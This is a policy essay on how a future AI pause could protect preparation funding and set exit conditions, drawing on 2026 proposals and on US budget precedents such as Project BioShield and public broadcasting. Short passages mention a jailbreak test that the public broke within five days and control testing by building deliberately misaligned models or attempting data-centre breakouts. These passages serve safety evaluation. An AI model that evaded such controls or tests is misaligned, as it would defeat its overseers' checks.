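# Ring-fenced funding and preparation deliverables as design features of an AI pause

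## Why a pause might need protected money and required tasks

An AI pause is a binding halt on training or improving AI models above a set level. Most people who propose one expect it to end. They want to use the time to research how to make AI systems safe, develop ways to test them and to check that other countries are keeping to the same limits, improve computer security, build new institutions, and make the public better able to absorb shocks such as sudden job losses. No general pause is in force as of December 2026.

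A government can stop training runs with a single order, but preparation takes years and needs funding every year, even after the alarm that prompted the order has faded. Two measures might keep the work going. Ring-fenced funding is money that the law reserves for one purpose, so that later budgets cannot easily take it. An exit condition is a requirement that someone must meet before the restrictions lift, such as finishing a working inspection system. Governments have used both for decades in other fields, including nuclear waste and virus research.

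### Where matters stand in December 2026

The public argument so far has mostly been about pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but left open when those tools should be used.

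The heads of the leading laboratories went further on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, though Hassabis added that the details needed work. They supported slowing down, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders supported forcing a pause, which Berkowitz describes as the more extreme alternative. David Sacks, a former Trump official, soon challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Amodei had already conceded that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

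On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". None of the four layers slows or halts development.

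The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

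Congress is considering three serious frontier AI bills and has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act as the first to address pacing directly. The draft would let a federal AI centre limit how quickly a company's models gain capability, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Under pacing, safety work has to keep up with new models, but each new model also reminds voters and budget committees why they are paying for that work. A pause removes these reminders because no new models appear.

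### Slow work behind a fast restriction

Verification is one part of the preparation that can be slow. A treaty to limit AI needs ways to check that no country is cheating, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that these need substantial time for testing and installation. Some of the steps have to be done in sequence. If governments begin only after a catastrophe, they may not have enough time.

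Meanwhile the restriction itself changes how dangerous things look. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which work on capabilities stops and safety research continues. The chance of catastrophe at any moment, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the most advanced models and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having models of that capability in use. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the added danger of pushing capability higher, since developers can't be sure how a new, stronger model will behave. The faster capability rises, the larger this term becomes.

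When a pause begins, dF/dt drops to zero and the second term vanishes immediately, whether or not anyone does safety research. The danger that returns when capability starts to rise again depends on S, which grows only through research. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research with 5 percent of computing power multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. With no dedicated computing power, the same formulas give about 0.60, since Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs none. With four times as much, they give about 0.21. So a year of pause with no dedicated computing power leaves nearly three times as much danger at the restart as a year with the quadrupled amount, although the two would look much alike from outside because in both, training has stopped and no stronger model has appeared. Gan stresses that the figures are assumptions for a scenario,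 and the model counts computing power, not salaries or budgets. But even with different numbers, a halt in training wouldn't show how much safer the restart will be.

If two years of a pause pass without a serious incident, a finance minister looking for savings could cite that record as a reason to cut the pause's funding. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers whether such a record should count as grounds for lifting restrictions and finds it weak evidence, because safety under the restrictions is little evidence of how safe development would be without them. The problem is worse for a pause that starts early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for an early start because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. This is a reasonable argument for caution,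 but it means that support for the pause would rest on a forecast from the beginning, and a successful pause would prevent that forecast from coming true.

Neglecting preparation could also cause the pause to collapse. Computing power keeps growing during a pause (in Gan's calibration it doubles every six months), so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could reach the frozen frontier. Its rival would have less time to respond, and both would need to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation between two countries is sustainable only through month 18.9. If both also carry out safety research and can verify each other's, it lasts to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling that cost rules cooperation out from the start. Preparation is supposed to deliver both cheaper monitoring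 and verified safety research. Even the longest of these periods falls well short of the five-year pause in the proposal that Gan uses as a test case.

### The commitment problem

The people who begin a pause will have left office before it ends. They may sincerely intend to fund ten years of research, but they can't vote on later budgets. The legislators who do will face a recession, an election or a foreign rival, and may never have believed in the danger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because today's decision-makers want to bind successors who have the power to reverse their decisions.

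Budgets contain many such promises. Eric Patashnik's *Political transaction costs, feedback effects, and policy credibility* describes budgeting as a form of contracting in which a government pledges, "not always credibly", to do certain things in the future. A British case shows how weak such a pledge can be. In 2002 the government introduced the Aggregates Levy, a tax on quarried materials, and reserved part of the revenue for a fund to reduce the local damage from quarrying. The government abolished the fund in its 2010 spending review without a matching cut in the tax, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London.

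Promises of this kind can still have value. Patashnik studied American trust funds, which reserve particular taxes for particular programmes, and found that they often gave programmes real protection from ordinary budget control. *Conclusions* (2000), the closing chapter of the book, rejects both the view that such commitments never last, because a legislature can repeal any law, and the opposite view that inherited commitments leave almost no room for choice. The funds worked best where they worked with officeholders' incentives instead of trying to override them.

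Social Security, the US public pension, is the model of successful ring-fenced funding. Franklin Roosevelt insisted that workers pay for it through their own payroll taxes so that, as he reportedly put it, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) quotes that remark alongside another observer's view that "a trust fund is only as secure as its beneficiaries are powerful."

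Funding for AI preparation has few strong defenders. Its benefits are spread thinly across everyone and arrive later, and the researchers it employs are too few to put much pressure on politicians. The powerful interest in a pause is the AI industry, which will want the restrictions lifted. If an exit condition keeps the restrictions in place until the inspection system works, the companies that most want to resume training have a reason to lobby for that system's budget, which a reserved fund would not give them. But Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying a condition regardless of its purpose, and notes that opponents of AI could spend just as freely to keep the restrictions in place after development had become safe.

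### Three ways preparation can fail

Money promised for work during a pause may never arrive, because a US agency generally needs an appropriation, a legislature's legal permission to spend, before it can spend public money. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by Congress's audit agency, GAO, classes this permission as lasting one year, several years or indefinitely. If it lasts one year, legislators can stop the work in any annual budget by not renewing the money. The glossary also defines an advance appropriation, which a legislature votes in one year for use in a later one.

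Putting money in a federal trust fund doesn't guarantee that it will be spent on its intended purpose. In ordinary law, a trustee holds property for somebody else and must follow the terms of the trust. A federal trust fund is usually an account that records money earmarked for a purpose, and Congress can change its terms at any time. Its surplus goes mostly into government bonds, and the Treasury spends the cash on other things. The Congressional Research Service explains that the balance is therefore a claim on future taxes or borrowing, not a store of real resources. Most trust fund programmes have permanent permission to spend, but that permission comes from the particular law, not from the name "trust fund". A levy on AI companies could therefore build up in such an account for years without paying for the laboratory it was meant to fund.

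**Earmarked money can displace other money.** Dedicating a particular tax's revenue to a particular purpose is called hypothecation, or earmarking. Suppose a government already spends $300 million a year on AI safety research, and a new levy raises $200 million for the same purpose. If the finance ministry then cuts its own contribution to $100 million, every dollar of the levy goes to safety research, but total spending is still $300 million. This is possible because money is fungible, meaning one dollar can easily replace another. IFS considers it usually impossible to verify that an earmarked tax rise has changed spending, because nobody has detailed plans for what the government would have spent without it. Ring-fencing the levy doesn't prevent this displacement, so the law would also have to set a minimum for the government's other safety funding.

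**The money is spent and the work is not finished.** A deliverable is a defined piece of preparation that someone can judge finished or unfinished. The certifier is the person or body with authority to make that judgement, and so to declare an exit condition met. The wording of a deliverable determines what counts as finished. For example, under the White House Accord, a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has kept its promise, even if the audit takes years.

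Research is harder to specify than hiring. Finke observes that easily verified conditions tend to be poor measures of safety, and cites a test of whether people could trick an AI system into producing harmful output. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on the test and had many individual successes, but none succeeded on all ten items. A certifier might well have approved the system based on that result. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten items within five days.

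More money would not have helped the certifier decide which result to believe, so the fund and the exit condition need to be designed separately, even though each depends on the other. A fund with no exit condition can pay for years of research that nobody is obliged to complete. If the condition has no fund behind it, the work may never start, and a later government will have to either keep the restrictions indefinitely or waive the condition. I expect most governments would waive it, since a legislature that can divert money from a fund can usually repeal a condition too. International law offers few models for doing better. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement.

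## What AI pause and pacing proposals say about money and exit conditions

Most proposals to stop or slow AI development include some condition for lifting the restrictions, but few include a way to pay for the work needed to meet it. The proposals also differ on what that work is and who should decide when it is finished, and some leave both questions open.

### The data centre moratorium

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed certain laws. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train new models in the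 data centres they already have.

Under Section 3(a), a site counts as an AI data centre if a company uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or cools the hardware with liquid. This second test stops a company from avoiding the law by describing an AI data centre as something else.

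Under section 3(b), nobody may start, continue or upgrade such a site until Congress has enacted one or more laws to "ensure" three sets of aims:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and to share the AI companies' wealth with the American people.
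- Data centres built after the moratorium do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities around them can approve or reject them.

There is one more requirement. A provision in one of those laws must expressly end the moratorium.

The deliverable here is legislation, and Congress would judge its own work, because the bill gives no agency or court the job of deciding whether a new law ensures the three sets of aims. Preventing job displacement could take a generation, or Congress could claim to have done it with a retraining programme. Either way, the moratorium would end when Congress passed a law saying so. Congress could even repeal the moratorium without securing any of the aims, because a later statute overrides an earlier one. The aims are therefore a political promise that does not legally bind Congress.

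The requirement for an express ending is still useful because, without it, a company could argue in court that some consumer protection law had already met the moratorium's aims and that the moratorium had lapsed. The requirement also keeps the restriction in place if Congress does nothing. Companies that wanted to build again would need majorities in both houses and a president willing to sign, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. An expiry date would protect the restriction much less, because its supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it.

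The bill contains no appropriation, levy or fund, either for the preparation or for enforcing the moratorium. Section 3(c) requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and allows subpoenas and inspections, but the department would have to staff this work from its existing budget. The reports must cover eleven topics, such as water use, noise, wages and greenhouse gas emissions, but none concerns the safety of AI models or the progress of the laws that would end the moratorium.

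The lack of money matters most for approving AI products. An agency that approves products before release needs skilled testers and reliable tests, which take years to assemble. The bill requires only that Congress enact the law creating this system, so building could resume the next day, while the agency still has no staff.

Section 4 bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without laws comparable to those section 3(b) describes. The ban would begin immediately, so the Secretary of Commerce would have to compare foreign laws with American laws that Congress had not yet written.

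Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. Her office's summary, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is nearly the same as the Senate one, but it describes harmful AI products as threatening "long-term economic and social stability" rather than "the future of humanity". Legislators might find it easier to claim success under the new wording, but neither phrase comes with a way to measure it.

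### What the extra time is for

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, gives more attention to the use of time than the bill does (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that the question for early pause proposals was always "what would you do with the extra time". He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment (whether an AI system's goals match what its developers intend) was, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

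In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build AI safely.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants a far longer pause. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's researchers think the halt could last for decades. Even if alignment were solved quickly, they think governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

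Yet the treaty mainly permits safety work rather than requiring it. Article IV lets a technical body grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, including for training runs above the ban's threshold. An appendix describes a later stage in which "the world directs capacity toward" alignment and the other problems, but it doesn't assign any country a share of the work or a date. MIRI presents the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

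*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, is more specific about how to use the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move nearly all chips into data centres that both can inspect, and set a common ceiling on AI capabilities. They raise the ceiling together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of them for alignment research inside guarded data centres. They also require AI developers to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as a way to speed up safety research.

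Plan A and Amodei's proposal both depend on having strong models to study, and Plan A also needs them to do research. MIRI's draft stops development earlier, so its preparation would depend mainly on people and today's models. MIRI considers it irresponsible to stake everything on AIs to do the research, because safe systems may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones may be misaligned. This disagreement affects any list of deliverables. If the research requires strong models, pausing too early makes the exit condition harder to meet, but if those models are too dangerous to use, waiting for them defeats the purpose of the pause.

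The AI Futures Project also describes a longer alternative, Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than a decade or so. In the comments on the project's announcement, one reader suggested using the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the scenario's writers replied that enhancement on that scale is very unlikely even within 60 years, and preferred more modest preparation, such as better public reasoning and monitoring that protects privacy. So even people who favour long delays have no agreed list of things to finish during them.

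### Who would pay

MIRI's draft has the clearest funding rule. Under Article III, Executive Council members fund the coalition's regular budget in shares the council sets. The council's only initial members are the United States and China. The money supports a technical body whose divisions track chips, check how their owners use them, control dangerous research and combine intelligence reports. None of the listed divisions does alignment research, although the body's director-general could create one that does.

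The same article requires consensus for the council's decisions, including, on its face, the adoption of the budget. If the United States and China disagree about relaxing the limits on training, the limits stay, but if they disagree about next year's budget, the coalition has no new budget, and Article III contains no fallback. Either government could therefore block new funding for the inspectors while formally complying with the treaty. Congress would also have to appropriate the American share.

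In Plan A, AI systems do much of the preparation. Astral Codex Ten describes tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work but doesn't specify a compute floor, a minimum share of computing power that companies would have to reserve for that work. It also describes a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays to everyone once AI can take most white-collar jobs. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. It is funded by explosive growth from ever more AI, so a government that had halted AI development could not count on that income.

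Amodei leaves the alignment work to AI developers, who would presumably pay for it themselves. His November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work inside a company), a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing. None is a rule about funding. PauseAI (2024), a proposal from the campaign group of that name, calls for an international agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate but does not mention who would fund it.

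Campaigners probably neglect funding because they have to win support for the restriction first, and a tax or spending commitment would give opponents something else to attack. But if they win in the middle of a crisis, legislators will probably pass the text that already exists, and funding will have to wait for a later bill.

### Four kinds of exit condition

An exit condition can depend on a law passed, a result demonstrated, a risk level reached or a consensus formed. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

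The exit condition in the Sanders bill is very easy to check, because anyone can find out whether Congress has passed a law. But passing a law is weak evidence that AI has become safer, and the legislators who certify the result also want credit for it.

A demonstrated result can be almost as easy to check when the task is well defined. Plan A requires equipment that can monitor what happens inside a data centre, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting it ready would take one to two years. Inspectors could test the equipment by secretly starting forbidden training runs and counting how many it detected. A treaty could set the required detection rate in advance.

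Alignment is much harder to demonstrate. MIRI's possible conditions for lifting its restrictions include a research field with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". Outsiders could examine such a record, but every success in it would come from systems weaker than the ones the restrictions are meant to prevent. MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so nobody could safely test solutions to them beforehand.

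Some proposals base their conditions on a level of risk. PauseAI would allow training above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if developers can guarantee safety, which amounts to a risk of zero. The AI Futures Project wants to wait until developers know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous systems safely. Amodei would let the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Nobody can apply the last two standards without a numerical threshold and a method for estimating whether it has been met.

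There is no agreed method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a law lifted restrictions when that chance fell below 1 percent, the choice of experts could decide whether the pause continued. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports giving governments the power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment science (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

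The best-known appeal to consensus is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control, along with "strong public buy-in". MIRI presents *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as one form such a ban could take. The Sanders bill quotes the statement in its findings but does not make scientific consensus a condition for ending its moratorium.

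Researchers could measure a consensus with a survey, but someone would first have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how large a majority counts as broad. Each choice could change the result. AI company employees might well answer differently from academic safety researchers, and the companies would have years to influence who entered the field. Public buy-in is easier to measure, since pollsters already ask Americans about AI pauses, but support for lifting a restriction can rise because people have grown tired of it. Neither survey measures safety directly. A scientific consensus is useful evidence only if the scientists have good reasons for it, so they would still need a way to demonstrate alignment, which is difficult.

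These problems are a reason to combine conditions, as MIRI does. Its list also includes controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. But the list appears in the discussion around the treaty, not in the articles that would bind governments. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend it by consensus and requires a review conference every three years, but sets no test that would oblige the council to lift restrictions. The technical body could also propose higher training thresholds, which either government could veto. In effect, either of the two powers could keep the restrictions in place for everyone, whatever the research has achieved. A country that disagreed could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

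PauseAI proposes that a new international agency approve each large training run. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would declare that a consensus exists.

### Conditional and fixed-term pauses

A government can avoid all these judgements by setting an end date. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 1,000 people signed in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With a fixed term, companies can work out what the restriction will cost them, and nobody has to certify anything for it to end. Rival countries may also accept a short, fixed halt more readily than one whose end depends on a scientific argument.

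A fixed-term pause ends whether or not anyone has done the preparation. A company can spend six months buying chips and planning its next model, then resume with no new safety measures. An exit condition would give the same company a reason to help finish the work, and it is better suited to uncertainty about how long the work will take. MIRI's researchers think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A government that fixed the term at five years would be guessing, and if that proved too short, extending the pause would require a new political victory just as the industry was preparing to restart.

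Amodei's most concrete proposal is a short, fixed wait. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially, but otherwise it would end on schedule. Lifland estimates that even a generous version, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

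Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates the corresponding delays at about two and four weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the coming acceleration, and sees some value in the practice. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

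The case for conditions is strong, but it assumes the restriction can last until someone meets them. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to doubt this. International agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Plan A assumes that each side might hide 1.5 percent of its computing power, and calculates that a secret project using that share could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems with equipment nobody could track. On this view, a conditional pause also has a time limit of unknown length, and a condition that takes 40 years to meet offers little protection if the agreement collapses after 15.

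That argument doesn't justify a fixed term, because an agreement can last long enough and still expire before the work is done. But it does mean that negotiators should ask how long each condition is likely to take to meet. A condition can also start with a minimum period and be reviewed regularly, so that governments see evidence of slow progress before the agreement is close to failing.

### Whether alignment has a finish

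A serious objection to a conditional pause is that alignment may never be finished. Evidence that one model behaves well is limited evidence about a more capable successor, which may find strategies that the earlier model could not. Astral Codex Ten similarly distinguishes between an alignment method that provably works for systems at the level of the best humans and one that can be relied on for superintelligence, which has to meet a higher standard. A law that lifts restrictions when researchers have "solved alignment" has to specify for which systems. If it means all possible systems, the condition may be impossible to meet.

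If the condition for ending a pause cannot be met, the pause becomes a permanent ban. PauseAI accepts this, writing that alignment may be unsolvable and that in this case "we should never allow training of such systems". This position is consistent, and it is reasonable if the danger is as great as PauseAI believes. But it removes one of the main advantages of an exit condition. Companies have no reason to pay for work that cannot lift the restriction, and governments that joined in the hope of resuming development would start looking for ways to withdraw.

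Plan A partly answers this by dividing the problem. Before raising the capability ceiling, the two governments have to decide whether the next systems are safe enough under specific restrictions. For systems at the level of the best humans, the case for safety rests mainly on control, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Security teams can test control by trying to break out of a data centre, or by building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether the safeguards catch them. These tests can miss weaknesses, but what they test is well defined and they can be completed.

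The answer does not extend to superintelligence, where Astral Codex Ten accepts that control would not work. Plan A hands some government powers to AI systems once people are "very certain" that the systems are fully aligned, around 2040 in the scenario. If those systems then need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, Astral Codex Ten says people should let them take that long. The stages turn much of the preparation into tasks with a recognisable end, but the last and most dangerous step still depends on someone being confident that it is safe.

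## Budgets voted years ahead: Project BioShield, public broadcasting and the Prevention Fund

If a pause's exit condition takes ten years to meet, the work needs ten years of funding. The US Congress votes much of the federal budget one year at a time, but it can also vote money for longer. Appropriations differ in how long the money lasts and, more importantly for a pause, in what has to happen before the funding stops.

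| Kind of appropriation | What Congress grants | What it takes to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Permission to commit money within one fiscal year, from October to September | Nothing: the money stops unless Congress votes for it again |
| Multi-year | Permission for a fixed period longer than one year | A new law, until the period ends |
| No-year | Permission that lasts until the agency has used the money | A new law |
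| Advance | Permission voted now that begins at least one fiscal year later | A new law |
| Mandatory | Permission in a permanent or long-running law, outside the annual budget bills | An amendment to that law |

Passing a new law is much harder than leaving an annually funded programme out of the next budget. Congress can also combine these types of funding, for example by approving money years ahead that never expires. A dedicated fee doesn't give the same protection. Reactor owners paid billions into the Nuclear Waste Fund, but the Energy Department still needed Congress's permission to spend the money.

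Advance money is also politically attractive. According to GAO's glossary, it counts in the budget totals of the year when it becomes available, not the year when Congress votes for it. Legislators can therefore make a long-term promise without using any of this year's budget. Their successors have less room for their own priorities, so they have a reason to take the money back.

### What each renewal costs

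Suppose a programme needs a new vote every year, and each vote carries a 15 percent chance of a serious cut. It has about a 44 percent chance (0.85^5) of avoiding a cut for five years, and a 20 percent chance of avoiding one for ten. If Congress instead votes all five years of money at the start, and the chance that a later Congress takes it back is 5 percent a year, the programme has a 77 percent chance (0.95^5) of keeping its money for all five years. Both rates are invented, but the second should usually be lower because taking money back requires a law.

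The formula also unrealistically assumes that every programme faces the same risk. If half of all programmes face no risk and the other half face 30 percent a year, the average first-year risk is still 15 percent, but 58 percent of programmes escape for five years, including all of the safe ones but only 17 percent of the exposed ones. AI preparation has few organised defenders, so it would probably be among the exposed, and 44 percent may be too optimistic for it.

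### Project BioShield

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox, nerve agents and similar threats. Drug companies saw little reason to develop products that might never sell. So Congress voted $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, and the Project BioShield Act of 2004 reserved the money for buying these products.

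*The Project BioShield Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) explains how the money created a market. The health department could sign a contract that fixed the price and quantity up to eight years before expected delivery. It could also pay up to half of the contract's value as the company met development milestones. Since Congress had already voted the money, a company could show its investors that the department was able to pay.

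The department committed $3.309 billion over ten years and signed contracts for 12 products. It spent $700 million on 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine, $476 million on 200,000 doses of botulism antitoxin, and $652 million on 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who could not safely take the standard one. The first and largest contract was with VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, which was to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million. The department cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone.

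Congress moved or cancelled another $2.291 billion, about 41 percent of the original sum:

- $1.825 billion went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that helps companies develop such products to the point where the government can buy them.
- $304 million went to basic research on biodefence and infectious disease.
- $137 million went to preparation for pandemic influenza.
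- Congress cancelled $25 million outright.

Most of this money stayed close to its original purpose, and some of it was probably better spent. The department had committed an average of $330 million a year, against the $560 million Congress had planned, and many candidate products weren't mature enough for a purchase contract. Congress had reserved the money for buying finished products, but the shortage was at the development stage. A fund for AI verification could have the same problem if it could only buy inspection equipment and nobody had invented that equipment yet.

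But the transfers also saved Congress from finding new money. It took $415 million a year from the BioShield reserve for BARDA in 2011, 2012 and 2013. In 2014, when the reserve had run out, it gave BARDA the same amount through an ordinary appropriation. Congress was evidently willing to pay for BARDA's work, but for three years it used money reserved for something else. This is a slightly different form of the displacement problem, and it was possible because a large unspent balance had built up.

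BioShield moved to annual votes in 2014. Congress provided $255 million that year, less than half the annual average of the original plan, but let the department keep the money until it was spent. Developers had told Congress that a multi-year fund helped them raise capital and persuade their own managers to back a product. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that NASA and the Defense Department run complicated multi-year purchases with annual appropriations. BioShield's later budgets support that view to some extent. Annual funding made the programme less predictable, but it continued, and Congress voted $510 million for 2016 and about $735 million for 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic.

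One of the research service's reasons why Congress might stop funding BioShield would apply equally to an AI pause. There had been no chemical, biological or nuclear terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, so legislators could decide the risk no longer justified the expense. Nobody could easily show how much safer the stockpile had made the country.

### Public broadcasting

Public broadcasters sought protection from politicians who disliked their programmes. In 1967 a commission set up by the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, proposed funding them through a tax on television sales, outside the annual budget. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that distributed federal money to local stations, but funded it through annual appropriations instead of the tax. From 1975 Congress voted the money two years ahead. According to the Congressional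 Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025), President Ford's White House had proposed five years and Congress shortened the period.

The arrangement lasted half a century. In March 2025 Congress voted CPB $535 million for fiscal year 2027, as usual. In July it cancelled that sum and the same amount for 2026, about $1.1 billion in total. Communications Daily's *House Again Approves CPB Funding Rescission; Advocates Predict Dire Consequences* (2025) gives the final House vote as 216 to 213, with two Republicans joining the Democrats against it. President Trump signed the law on 24 July, and CPB announced on 1 August that it was closing.

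A rescission is a law that cancels money Congress has already approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose one and limits Senate debate on it, so a simple majority can pass it. Most spending bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so one party can cancel money that may have needed both parties' support to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), no president had won a rescission bill under the act since 1992. Advance funding had looked more secure than it was partly because of that 33-year gap.

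The two-year lead still made the cut harder. With annual funding, CPB's opponents could have left it out of the 2026 budget and waited for the money to run out that September. Instead they had to pass a law, which would have failed if two more Republicans had voted against it. CPB could then have kept its funding until September 2027, well after the next congressional election.

In April 2025 the White House also tried to dismiss three of CPB's five sitting directors, and CPB went to court to keep them. Even if the funding for AI preparation were secure, a hostile government could try to replace the people who decide how to spend it.

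### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

Mandatory funding should be the safest kind, since it continues until Congress amends the law that provides it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance reform, created the Prevention and Public Health Fund with mandatory funding. The fund was to provide $500 million in its first year and $2 billion a year from 2015, permanently, for work such as vaccination and preventing chronic disease.

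Congress began cutting the Prevention Fund within two years of creating it. A law of February 2012 cut $6.25 billion from the fund over the next nine years, mainly to help pay for postponing a cut in Medicare payments to doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which funded medical research among other things, took another $3.5 billion. After further changes in 2018, the fund was not due to reach $2 billion a year until 2028, thirteen years later than originally planned.

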